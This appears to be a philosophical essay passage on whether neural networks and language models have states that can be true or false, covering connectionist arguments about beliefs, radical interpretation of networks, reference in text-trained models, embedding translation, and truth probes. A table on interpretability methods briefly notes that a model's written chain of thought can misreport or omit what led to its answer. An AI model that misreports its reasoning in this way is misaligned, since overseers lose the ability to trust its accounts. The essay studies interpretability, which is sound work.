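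The network also can't represent a fruit that is out of view, or represent that one fruit is a lemon if another is. It can deny that something is a lemon only by classifying it as a lime. Nothing in it distinguishes believing that a fruit is a lemon from wanting it to be one. Shea says that his theory does not extend to the kind of concepts people use in thought, which they can combine freely. So the network's state has a truth condition and can be false, but it lacks most of the structure that a truth theory uses to derive the truth conditions of sentences from the meanings of words.

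### A network without separate beliefs

The lemon network represents one fruit at a time. A person also has thousands of beliefs that she isn't thinking about, and a network stores whatever corresponds to these in its connections. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like certain networks of this kind, there are no such things as beliefs.

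Ramsey, Stich and Garon started from how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. We might say that Henry woke from a nap and had forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. We also assume that a belief can affect someone's thinking on one occasion and not on another. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs, and a butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the train. Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both, and we assume that there is a fact about which he used.

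Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 sentences, ten true and six false. They encoded each sentence as a string of zeros and ones, with half the string for the animal and half for the rest of the sentence. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

| Sentence | Animal | Rest of the sentence | In the training set? | Network's answer |
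|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | yes | true |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | yes | false |
| Cats have legs | 11001100 | 00111100 | no | true |
| Cats have scales | 11001100 | 00110000 | no | false |

According to Ramsey and colleagues, the belief that dogs have fur isn't located anywhere in particular in this network. Each answer depends on many connections, which also contribute to many other answers. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether that belief was active when the network classified "Cats have fur" as true.

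Ramsey and colleagues also trained a second network in the same way on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added sentence. Both stored the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could see no common feature that a scientist could describe in terms of units and connections and use in a law. They called the networks that store this information a "chaotically disjunctive set", but ordinary psychology treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a real kind.

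Their conclusion was conditional on human memory working like this, which they did not claim. They expected some readers to treat the argument as a reason to reject the models instead.

If the argument works, it shows that the network's beliefs are not separate causes, but something in the network could still be true or false. When the network receives the code for "Cats have scales" and its output is near 0, it has classified that sentence as false, correctly, because cats don't have scales. An output near 1 would have been wrong. We can say this without finding a part of the network that stores the fact about cats. But it is difficult to decide what the codes are about, since the network has never had contact with cats. The codes stand for cats because Ramsey and colleagues used them that way.

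Ramsey and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who observed that when a distributed system fails to represent the world correctly, we can't always trace the failure to one of its parts. This resembles Quine's point about the mineralogists' failed prediction. But each of the mineralogists' beliefs could still be true or false, and the network's answer about cats can likewise be false even if no single connection caused the error.

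### Looking for separate states

Several critics thought that the network contained a separate state for each sentence. One suggestion was that a sentence's encoding is the pattern of activity it produces in the hidden layer. "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), a point in four-dimensional space, and each sentence has its own point.

Ramsey and colleagues replied that patterns of activity don't last long enough to be beliefs. Someone may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it today, but the network has a given pattern only while it is processing the corresponding sentence, and it can have only one at a time. This is a good reason not to identify stored beliefs with patterns, but a pattern could still be part of a judgement that is true or false, because people also make judgements one at a time.

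A second suggestion was that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce a pattern, as sugar is disposed to dissolve even when no water is nearby. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that the dispositions last, but objected that they can't act separately. Clouseau's belief about the hotel can lead him to his conclusion while his belief about the train plays no part. In the network, the same connections underlie both dispositions, so we can't say that only one of them led to the conclusion.

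Dispositions can still have truth conditions. If a network is disposed to accept "Dogs have fur" and reject "Cats have gills", we can count how many of these dispositions are correct. We can no longer explain how Clouseau reached his conclusion, which matters a great deal in psychology, but his conclusion can still be false.

Smolensky disputed the claim that networks with the same belief have nothing in common that could figure in a law. A simpler network than the one in the experiment shows how they might. Suppose it has three inputs and no hidden layer, its output is "true" if the weighted sum of its inputs is above 1, and the code for "Dogs have fur" is (1, 0, 1). Only the first and third weights then matter to this sentence:

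| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Sum for "Dogs have fur" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Another network | 2.0 | 3.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

The two networks have very different weights, but both accept the sentence, and in both, weight 1 plus weight 3 is more than 1. The networks that accept it are therefore not a chaotic collection. The condition is much more complicated for a network with a hidden layer, but it is still a condition on the weights. Meeting this condition doesn't make the belief a separate cause, because weight 1 may also affect how the network responds to "Dogs have paws".

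Shea looks to clusters for what different networks have in common. Two networks with different connections, and even different numbers of units, can sort the same samples into the same groups. Clusters can also explain why networks often do well on new samples, which produce patterns in existing clusters. For example, Jeffrey Elman trained networks to predict the next word in a text, giving each word an arbitrary code. Their hidden layers separated nouns from verbs, and words for animate things from words for inanimate ones. If the network treats a new noun correctly because the noun's pattern falls among those of other nouns, we explain the success by saying what the cluster represents.

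This is a plausible answer to the worry about what networks have in common, but it doesn't give each belief a place of its own. In the network that judged sentences about animals, the hidden layer might have formed one cluster for true sentences and another for false ones. The first cluster would contain both "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", so it would represent something about sentences rather than about dogs. Researchers who probe language models for truth are looking for this sort of distinction.

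Andy Clark defended beliefs against the 1990 argument with a position he called dog-legged realism, which Stich thought clever but did not accept. Clark also suggested that in networks whose activity keeps changing after an input arrives, the vehicles may be attractors, the stable patterns the activity settles into. An attractor is a better candidate than a passing pattern for something that persists, though a network is not at every attractor at once.

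Other replies accept that the network has no separate states for beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* argues that this would not show that beliefs don't exist. Quantum physics has no category for tables and chairs, but nobody concludes that they don't exist. On this view, a person or network as a whole could have a true belief even if no part of it was that belief.

### Maps, accuracy and truth

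Churchland came to think that truth was the wrong standard for most of what brains do. In *Plato's Camera* (2012), he compared a trained activation space to a map of some domain, such as faces or colours, and the pattern of activity at a given moment to a pointer showing where we are on the map. Maps can be more or less accurate, and he thought this accuracy was more basic than the truth of sentences, since animals without language have maps too. Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who defend theories of structural representation, also hold that some vehicles represent by having a structure similar to that of the thing they represent.

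A simple road map shows how accuracy differs from truth. It has three towns, and we compare two versions of it with the real distances, in kilometres:

| | Ashby to Burford | Ashby to Corton | Burford to Corton | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distance | 3 | 4 | 6 | |
| First map | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Second map | 3.3 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 0.43 |

The first map is more accurate on average, but someone using it would wrongly conclude that Burford is not twice as far from Corton as from Ashby. Someone using the second map would get this right, because all its distances are 10% too long and so their ratios are correct. A map with a worse overall fit can therefore support a true claim when a map with a better fit supports a false one.

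We can call either map true or false only after we specify what its points stand for, which of its relations represent something, and how precise it is supposed to be. Together these determine its truth condition. For example, depending on the precision we choose, we can get from the first map either the false claim that Burford and Corton are exactly 5 km apart or the true claim that they are 5 km apart, give or take 2 km.

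Degrees of fit also depend on the first two of these, since the same triangle of distances could fit three towns or three musical chords. A theory that replaces truth with accuracy avoids only the choice of a standard, and still needs an account of what the parts of the map are about.

The way a system uses a map may supply a standard of accuracy. If a rat uses a map of its surroundings only to choose the shorter of two paths, we have reason to interpret the map as representing comparisons of distance but not exact distances. Some of the map's features may have no standard because nothing the rat does requires one. In those respects, the map fits the surroundings to some degree, but there may be no fact about whether it is true.

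The pointer, by contrast, represents one thing as being in one place. Someone in Burford whose pointer is on Corton is wrong about where she is, however accurate the map is. In the lemon network, the arrangement of regions is like the map, and the pattern for the yellow lime is like the pointer. The arrangement can be a fairly good guide to fruit in general even though the network is wrong about this lime.

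### Decoding and statistical dependence

Neuroscientists often study states that represent a quantity, such as how far an object is to the left or right. Eliasmith describes these states as codes. Neurons encode the world through its effects on them, and a decoding rule recovers a property of the world from their activity. On his account, this rule determines which property the activity attributes to its referent.

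Here is a simplified example with two neurons. Let *x* be an object's position in degrees, with positive numbers to the right, and suppose the neurons usually fire at these rates:

- right neuron: *R* = 50 + 2*x*
- left neuron: *L* = 50 − 2*x*

Subtracting the second from the first gives 4*x*, so the decoding rule is *x* = (*R* − *L*)/4. If the object is 10 degrees to the right, the rates should be 70 and 30, and the rule gives 10. But neurons are noisy, so the rates might be 72 and 28, and the rule would give 11. We choose the rule that makes such errors as small as possible over the whole range of inputs, so one error does not change what the activity means.

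Is a state that represents an object at 11 degrees false when the object is at 10? Eliasmith thinks that philosophers divide representations into right and wrong too quickly. Someone who has just seen a black dog can say that it was black and not white, but if we ask her to pick out its shade from samples that differ less and less, she will eventually choose the wrong one. By a strict standard she has misrepresented the dog, and so has everyone else who has seen one. Eliasmith would rather call representations better or worse, and says that anyone who calls them right or wrong has to defend a standard of precision.

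How the state is used might set the standard here too. If the animal is reaching for the object with a paw that covers 5 degrees, a one-degree error makes no difference, and we can reasonably call the state true. The objection to rough truth also doesn't apply to this kind of accuracy, because 11 degrees is close to 10 in a definite respect. It is less clear how the idea applies to classifying a cat as a dog, because that error isn't measured in degrees.

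Eliasmith holds that a neural state refers to the external causes on which its activity statistically depends most, across all the conditions in which the animal might meet them. He measures this dependence by mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another.

Suppose an animal meets 50 dogs, 50 cats and 100 other things. Its "dog" state is active for every dog, the 10 cats it meets at dusk, and nothing else.

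| Possible referent | Encounters where state and referent disagree | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 10 | 0.62 |
| Dogs and cats | 40 | 0.40 |
| Dogs, and cats at dusk | 0 | 0.88 |

The measure gives "dogs" a higher score than "dogs and cats", which is what we want. But it gives the last row the highest score, and on that reading the animal has never made a mistake. Eliasmith excludes such candidates because they mention a condition, and we can't measure how strongly a state depends on cats-at-dusk across all conditions when most conditions aren't dusk. This restriction on the candidates, rather than the statistics, rules out the last row.

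He then distinguishes what the state refers to in general from what it refers to on one occasion. Over all conditions, the "dog" state depends most on dogs, which helps to fix the rule that gives it its content. On this evening, however, it depends most on the cat in front of the animal. The state therefore attributes the properties of a dog to a cat, which gives it the subject, predicate and error that a false representation needs.

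He excludes the cat from the general referent partly because the animal has another state, the "cat" state, which depends on that cat more strongly over all conditions. This reason would not apply to an animal with no "cat" state. Such an animal would be much like the speaker who held only the seven sentences "That is a cow", whose word we could interpret so that he was right about the horse too.

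## Interpreting a neural network from scratch

Davidson's radical interpreter has only a speaker's behaviour and surroundings to go on. Someone interpreting an artificial network can also record the activity of every unit, change it, and run the network again on the same input to see the effect. Critics complained that Davidson's interpreter had too little evidence to determine what people mean. We can use networks to find out how much the extra evidence helps.

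### What the interpreter may look at

In 1974 David Lewis replied to Davidson with a version of the task that gives the interpreter more information. The interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis did not present this as a practical task, since nobody has all those facts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) proposes a version for computers, in which the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. Researchers can get nearly all of the computational facts about an artificial network.

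Chalmers wants to identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because the same concepts could be active in a loan-assessment system whether it believes that banks often turn down members of a certain group or has the goal of turning them down. He therefore proposes "thought logging", or keeping a running list of a system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

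No log could be complete, because any belief arguably comes with endlessly many others, as the belief about John's three dogs did. But a log could be limited to the judgements a system is actively making. Chalmers would look for these judgements in a network's activity and for its standing beliefs in its weights. He doesn't think the architecture has to be built around beliefs, so the networks of Ramsey and colleagues, which didn't store each belief in a separate place, do not rule out the project.

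According to many theories of content, the interpreter should look at what a state carries information about, how the system uses the state, or both. Chalmers describes a case from 2024 that involves both. Researchers studying Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model (a network trained to predict the next word in a text), found a direction in its activation space that was especially active for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction has something to do with the bridge. However, other bridges can activate it too, so the interpreter still has to decide whether it means the Golden Gate Bridge and is sometimes wrong, or means something broader and is right. She has the same problem here as with the man who said "That is a cow" of a horse at dusk, even though she can now look inside the system.

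Chalmers found in January 2025 that all the popular methods fell well short of a thought log:

| Method | What researchers do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Disrupt the activity behind an answer such as "Paris", then restore parts of it to see which ones bring the answer back | Covers one prespecified fact at a time. After researchers edit a model to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it may still not name the tower when asked about towers in Rome |
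| Probes | Train a classifier to read a proposition off the activity | Usually needs a separate probe for each proposition, and researchers must already know when the proposition is true |
| Sparse auto-encoders | Train a second network to redescribe the activity using a few features out of millions | Finds concepts more easily than whole propositions |
| Chain of thought | Read the reasoning that a model writes out | The written reasoning can misreport or omit what led to the answer |

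The first three also have no obvious way to tell a belief from a goal.

### What could count as holding true

Davidson's interpreter can often see that someone accepts a sentence before she knows what it means. It is harder to say what acceptance would be in a language model. A model can produce a sentence without accepting it, as when it continues a fairy tale by writing that the wolf put on a nightcap. It can also give a sentence a high probability without accepting it, because the probability is for those words coming next. After "In the story, the moon was made of", "cheese" could be far more probable than "rock".

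A better test is whether the model gives the same answer however we put the question. Chalmers suggests that giving the same answer every time is evidence of a belief, which is true if the answer is correct and false if it isn't. If the answer changes with the prompt, the model may have no stable belief on the matter. But to apply this test we have to know which prompts express the same question, and a radical interpreter doesn't know that yet.

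We could also look for an internal state that is active when the model treats a sentence as true and that affects what it does next. Such a state would be closer to an attitude than any single output is. But researchers usually find these states by training a probe on sentences they have already sorted into true and false. They thus assume that "cow" means cow in the model's text. That is reasonable for a model trained on English, but a radical interpreter isn't entitled to assume it. Most work on the beliefs of language models is therefore not radical interpretation, even when it uses evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacked.

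### What charity would require

Chalmers expects any system with beliefs and desires to obey some version of the principle that it does what it believes will bring about what it wants. This resembles the part of charity that requires a subject to be consistent. By itself it allows some very odd interpretations. Suppose the chess program moves its queen to f8, and the move does win:

| | Goal | Belief about the move | Does the move make sense? | Is the belief true? |
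|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | to win | it will win | yes | yes |
| Second reading | to lose | it will lose | yes | no |

If the program plays well, the second reading will fit all of its moves but make the program wrong about nearly every one. The interpreter can prefer the first reading only by assuming that the subject is mostly right, which is the other part of charity.

Looking inside the program doesn't remove this need. Suppose a unit is highly active whenever the program has a winning position. On the first reading its activity means "I am winning", and on the second it means "I am losing". We would choose the first because the unit's activity correlates with winning. But when we use this kind of information to decide what a state means, we choose the meaning that makes the state usually correct, much as charity chooses meanings that make sentences mostly true.

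Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should also expect the subject to have the beliefs that she would have in its situation. A language model's situation is very unlike hers, since it may have learned only from text. If much of that text repeated the myth that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, the model might repeat it. It makes more sense to attribute a false belief to the model than to give "see" an odd meaning, because its training text explains the mistake, just as poor light explained the mistake about the horse. But this assumes that the model's words are about the Wall and the Moon.

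### Causes that speakers share

In essays later collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson argued that what a person's simplest thoughts are about depends on causes she shares with someone else. Suppose a child sees a cow and says "cow". The cow caused her to say it, but so did the activity in her optic nerves. Davidson thought nothing about the child alone singles out the cow as the cause that matters.

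Suppose a teacher is watching too. The teacher responds to the cow and to what the child says about it, and the child comes to respond to both the cow and the teacher. The causal chains leading to their responses meet at the cow, whereas the activity in the child's nerves belongs only to her own chain. Davidson called this triangulation, because the child, the teacher and the cow form a triangle. It also allows for error. If the child calls a horse a cow and the teacher does not, one of them can be wrong. Davidson didn't think this was enough for thought, since animals that hunt together also respond to their prey and to each other. He held that thought also requires communication in language.

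The lemon-sorting network has part of such a triangle. The engineers and the network both respond to the fruit on the belt, and the engineers correct the network's mistakes. But training only changes the network's connections, and the network doesn't respond to the engineers as observers of the same fruit.

A model trained only on text has a less direct causal link to lemons. Lemons affected people, who wrote about them, and the model learned from that writing. When someone discusses lemons with the model, the nearest cause they share is the text in front of them. If we always chose the nearest shared cause, the model's states would be about words. Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether such a model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks it can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language. People also know Aristotle only through texts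 and talk about him, but Davidson could reply that they first learned to triangulate on things like cows and lemons.

Triangulation may not be the only way to choose between the cow and the nerves. Eliasmith's account selects the external causes that a state depends on most over all conditions, which doesn't require a second observer. Triangulation also leaves some ambiguity. If the child and the teacher stand on the same side of the cow, the side facing them is also a shared cause, as are any number of undetached cow parts.

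### Whether text-trained models refer

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five positions and adds a sixth of his own. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to one another, from referential semantics, which concerns how words relate to things.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Reference through the model's internal structure | Reference through links to people and their texts |
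|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | no | no | no |
| Inference only | yes | no | no |
| Structural similarity | yes | yes | no |
| Communicative chains | yes | no | yes |
| Chatbots only | yes | no | only after training on human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | yes | yes | yes |

He suspects that people who hold the first position really mean the second, because models are too small to have memorized every inference they get right. If so, the main dispute is over reference.

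The case for structural similarity rests on how alike the spaces of different models are. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by lining up the word vectors of two languages, without using any translations. Søgaard argues that this would have been impossible if models had learned only syntax or inferential semantics. That doesn't seem right. If English speakers and German speakers make similar inferences with "dog" and "Hund", the two words will have similar places in their languages, and we might match them that way without knowing that either refers to dogs.

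He anticipates part of this worry by separating weak from strong reference. Weak reference is a relation to another representation of the world, such as the vectors of a model trained on images, and strong reference is a relation to the world itself. He claims only that the evidence supports weak reference. But a sentence about dogs is true or false because of dogs, so weak reference alone does not give it a truth condition.

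Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that models inherit reference from human language. In his view, much of the debate has wrongly focused on whether models have mental states with content. He thinks we should instead ask whether they use words as ordinary speakers do, and ordinary speakers rely on a language that already exists.

Grindrod adapts an account of names by the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a community associates a body of information with each name's bearer. Producers can add to this information because they deal with the bearer directly, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we all refer to Aristotle when we use it, even if some of what we have heard about him is false. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. Unlike a parrot, they have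 stored the associated information and can rephrase it, expand on it and answer questions about it.

Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular practice, which helps explain how someone called Aristotle can share the philosopher's name without confusion. Grindrod drops this requirement and cites a proposal that what people say after an utterance can help determine what a word in it referred to.

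On this account, when a model prints "Aristotle taught Alexander", the sentence has its ordinary truth condition. English and its speakers determine that condition, so the model's own pattern of inferences doesn't have to. The account is plausible for the sentences a model prints, but it doesn't tell us whether any state inside the model is true or false, because it relies on how people use public words.

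Grindrod doubts that next-word prediction gives a model such states. A model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing would presumably learn to predict it well too. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière had suggested that training on human feedback could make the difference, since people can reward a model for saying what is true. Grindrod replies that this training is too marginal, because models were already impressive without it. But Chalmers notes that reinforcement learning on written chains of reasoning has led to increasingly strong performance in mathematics and elsewhere, which makes it harder to call all training beyond next-word prediction marginal.

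Søgaard has a different objection to the view that only chatbots refer. Suppose a model is already so good at conversation that training on feedback changes none of its weights. The resulting chatbot is identical to the original model, but on this view only the chatbot and its copies refer to anything, which he finds absurd. Yet the two women who accept "Water contains hydrogen" are also alike inside, and most philosophers think they refer to different substances. Anyone who accepts that case will allow that identical models can differ in whether they refer. The objection is stronger if it is about the role of history, since it is hard to see why a round of training that changed nothing should matter so much.

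He also worries that communicative chains make reference too easy. Two models might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has linked doors with slamming and the other because it has linked them with Benny. Both learned from the same sentence and so have the same link to its author, but the first seems to understand it better. Grindrod can partly answer this, since he also requires consumers to have stored the right information. This answer moves him closer to Søgaard's sixth position, on which internal structure and external links both contribute.

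### Whether psychology favours rabbits

Quine would object to any of these positions that supposes there is one correct account of what a model's words refer to. If deviant schemes of reference, such as the one on which "gavagai" refers to undetached rabbit parts, fit everything speakers do, they should also fit everything a model prints. Some of his critics hoped simplicity would exclude such schemes. Evans and Crispin Wright argued that, under certain conditions, the simplicity of a theory of reference can be evidence that it is true, and the ordinary scheme seems simpler.

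Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, replied with a deviant scheme that divides reference over the parts of things, and argued that it is structurally as simple as the ordinary one. Wright also had a criterion of psychological simplicity, which threatened this scheme too. Calvo Garzón thought this criterion would have some support if people think in a language of thought, a system of inner sentences made up of inner words, because a speaker with a single inner word for rabbits might then fit the ordinary scheme more naturally. But he argued that psychological simplicity favours neither scheme if the mind is more like the networks Jeffrey Elman trained to predict words, which feed some of their earlier activity back in as they process a sentence.

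If he is right, looking inside a network of this kind won't show that the ordinary scheme is psychologically simpler. His conclusion depends on how minds work, and it removes an argument against Quine but doesn't add one for him.

Churchland hoped to use Laakso and Cottrell's measure of similarity to develop a robust theory of translation between networks. Calvo Garzón replied that the measure still allowed many translations of one network into another. More recent work on matching spaces is relevant to both claims.

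### Matching two spaces without shared inputs

If two spaces are irregular enough, we may be able to match them without the shared inputs that Laakso and Cottrell relied on. Suppose one network has patterns A, B and C, with AB = 3, AC = 4 and BC = 5. Another has X, Y and Z, with XZ = 6, YZ = 8 and XY = 10, and we don't know which inputs produced any of these patterns. There are six ways to pair them. For each, we multiply every distance in the first network by the corresponding distance in the second and add the results:

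| A, B and C paired with | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Z, X, Y | 3×6 + 4×8 + 5×10 | 100 |
| Z, Y, X | 3×8 + 4×6 + 5×10 | 98 |
| X, Z, Y | 3×6 + 4×10 + 5×8 | 98 |
| X, Y, Z | 3×10 + 4×6 + 5×8 | 94 |
| Y, Z, X | 3×8 + 4×10 + 5×6 | 94 |
| Y, X, Z | 3×10 + 4×8 + 5×6 | 92 |

The total is highest when short distances are paired with short ones and long with long, which happens only in the first row. If both triangles were equilateral, all six pairings would score the same.

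Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text encoders, networks that turn a whole passage into one vector. They gave a million passages to one encoder and a different million to another. They then trained a translator, vec2vec, to convert vectors between the two spaces without any matched pairs. A vector translated there and back had to end up near where it started, translation had to preserve the similarities between pairs of vectors, and another network had to be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones. In one test, dropping either of the first two requirements reduced the translator's accuracy from 91% to zero.

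To measure accuracy, they translated a passage's vector and checked whether the nearest vector in the other space belonged to the same passage. There were usually 8,192 candidates, though only 800 for tweets. Encoders built on the same base network hardly needed a translator, since their vectors already matched almost perfectly. These are the results for encoders built on different ones:

| Material | Translations with the right nearest vector |
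|---|---|
| Text like the training passages | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Text like the training passages, to or from an encoder also trained on images | 0–72% |

The first row is impressive because accuracy without translation was zero. In the last two rows, the match was much less reliable for unfamiliar subjects and for an encoder trained differently. Training the translator was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best attempt.

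In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) got similar or better results with a much simpler method. He grouped the vectors in each space into about 20 clusters and paired the clusters by a calculation like the one for the triangles, using similarities instead of distances. He then looked for a rotation or reflection that lined up the two spaces, and refined it step by step. The method picked out the right passage 96–100% of the time, which suggests that the spaces have similar shapes and differ mostly in orientation. One pair of encoders needed 30 clusters, and even then the method occasionally settled on a worse match, with about 90% accuracy. Dar used the same encoders and text collection as Jha and colleagues, so his results do not show that matching would work better on medical records.

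### Why a unique match doesn't fix reference

If only one pairing preserves the distances between patterns, we can't translate one network into another however we like. In the triangles, a manual that translated A as X would get the distances wrong. This counts against the idea that there are many equally good ways to translate one network into another, at least when their spaces are irregular and a good translation has to preserve distances.

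Matching patterns by the distances between them doesn't tell us what any of them refer to. Suppose A refers to dogs and we match it with Z, so we take Z to refer to dogs as well. A proxy function could make both refer instead to the proxies of dogs, where each dog's proxy might be the whole world minus that dog. The distances would stay the same and A would still match Z, because we found the match without using any facts about what the patterns refer to.

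Jha and colleagues recovered information about private emails from translated vectors, in as many as 80% of cases for some pairs of encoders. They could do so because they translated the vectors from an unknown space into the space of an encoder they already knew how to use, which let them apply an interpretation they already had. Similarly, Quine thought that we say what a stranger's words refer to by matching them with our own.

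A richer network can remove some ambiguities, but not the kind that a proxy function creates. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes a removable ambiguity in models that do modular addition in two languages. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit, as hours do on a clock. With a limit of 5, 3 + 4 = 2. If we double every number, so that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3, all the sums remain correct. For example, 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 + 4 = 1. Addition alone therefore can't determine which number word in one language corresponds to which in the other.

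Adding multiplication would rule out the alternatives. For example, doubling turns 2 × 2 = 4 into 4 × 4 = 3, which is wrong because 16 is 1 more than a multiple of 5. The experiments supported the general idea, since corresponding numbers were more likely to line up across the two languages when the model had learned relations that ruled out the alternatives.

Extra relations help here because doubling changes the numbers but keeps the ordinary meanings of "plus" and "times". A proxy function changes those meanings too. We could let the five number words refer to five planets, and let "plus" and "times" stand for operations on planets that mirror addition and multiplication. Every true equation would still be true. We could reinterpret any further relation words in the same way.

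Renumbering a network's units also leaves everything working as before, for the simpler reason that we have only listed the same units in a different order. If we swap the two units in the lemon network along with their connections, the pattern for the yellow lime changes from (0.7, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.7). The sum is still 1.2, so the pattern is still in the lemon region.

| Change | What changes | What stays the same |
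|---|---|---|
| Renumbering the units | the order of the coordinates | all distances and whatever the patterns refer to |
| Doubling in modular addition | which number each number word refers to | the meaning of "plus" and the truth of every sum |
| Applying a proxy function | what the words refer to, including words for relations | the network and the truth value of every sentence |

Søgaard considers a related objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. Given enough objects, we can define relations among them with any structure we like, so sharing a structure with the world seems trivial. Søgaard replies that we don't choose the relation between vectors, because the model uses a fixed measure of similarity. He adds that the relations in a model of the world must be ones we can interpret, such as distance in time or being a kind of animal.

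The first reply fixes the relation among the vectors but leaves open which relation among things it should correspond to. Dogs resemble wolves more than they resemble teapots, and we can define a relation that holds among the proxies of dogs, wolves and teapots in the same pattern. To exclude this relation, we would have to say that resemblance is more natural than the relation we made up. Lewis later defended a view of this kind, and Jackman relied on something similar when he assumed that cows form a natural kind. Søgaard's second reply is similar, since he wants relations that we recognize. But we recognize them by using words such as "earlier" and "animal", and Quine would apply the proxy function to those words as well.

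## What experiments on truth and belief in language models show

Because proxy functions don't change any sentence's truth value, researchers can ask whether a language model distinguishes true sentences from false ones without settling what its words refer to. Many train probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. Others change a single fact in a trained model and check what else changes. Both groups are looking for something in the model like Davidson's attitude of holding a sentence true.

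### How to train a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed what has become the usual procedure:

1. They collected statements whose truth values they knew, half of them true. One set had 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. They gave the model one statement at a time and recorded the activity in one layer at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole statement. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers.
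3. They subtracted the average of these lists from each one. Call the result *h*.
4. Using 70% of the statements, they looked for a list of weights, *w*, that made the following formula come out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

5. They tested the probe on the remaining 30%, and then on statements of other kinds.

We calculate *w* · *h* by multiplying each weight by the corresponding number in *h* and adding the results. The function σ turns this total into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The weights also define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction.

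Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every pair correctly, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means it ranks every pair the wrong way round.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes with thousands of weights could find a pattern even in an untrained model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four types of probe on its activity. On new statements about animals, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the model's trained weights, they were all 1.0, so the probes were picking up something the model had learned.

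### What a probe might be reading

That something could be truth, but it could also be what people say is true, or a simpler feature that usually goes with both. For example, a probe might respond to whether two names often occur together in text. These possibilities come apart only on some statements:

| Statement | Is it true? | Do people say it? | Do the names often occur together? |
|---|---|---|---|
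| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | no | yes |
| People can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon | no | often | yes |

If the model tracks which names occur together, the state the probe reads could at most be right or wrong about words, so it would not be false if Paris moved to Australia. If the model tracks what people say, its state might represent only that people say Paris is in France. Or it might be a belief about Paris itself, which would be false if the training text was wrong, as with the myth about the Great Wall.

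### The trouble with "not"

In early work from 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements and got high accuracy. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels. They paired each question's "yes" answer with its "no" answer and looked for a direction on which the two scores added up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. Giving every answer 0.5 would also satisfy this, so they added a penalty for indecision. If the two scores are *a* and *b*, the quantity to minimize is:

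(1 − *a* − *b*)² + (the smaller of *a* and *b*)²

Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two answers give 0.01, which is better than the 0.25 given by the less decisive scores of 0.5 and 0.5. But scores of 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01. A probe therefore does well if it gives the two answers opposite scores, and it can do that by tracking any of many features of sentences. For example, people who accept a statement usually reject its negation, so a probe for common opinion would do as well as a probe for truth.

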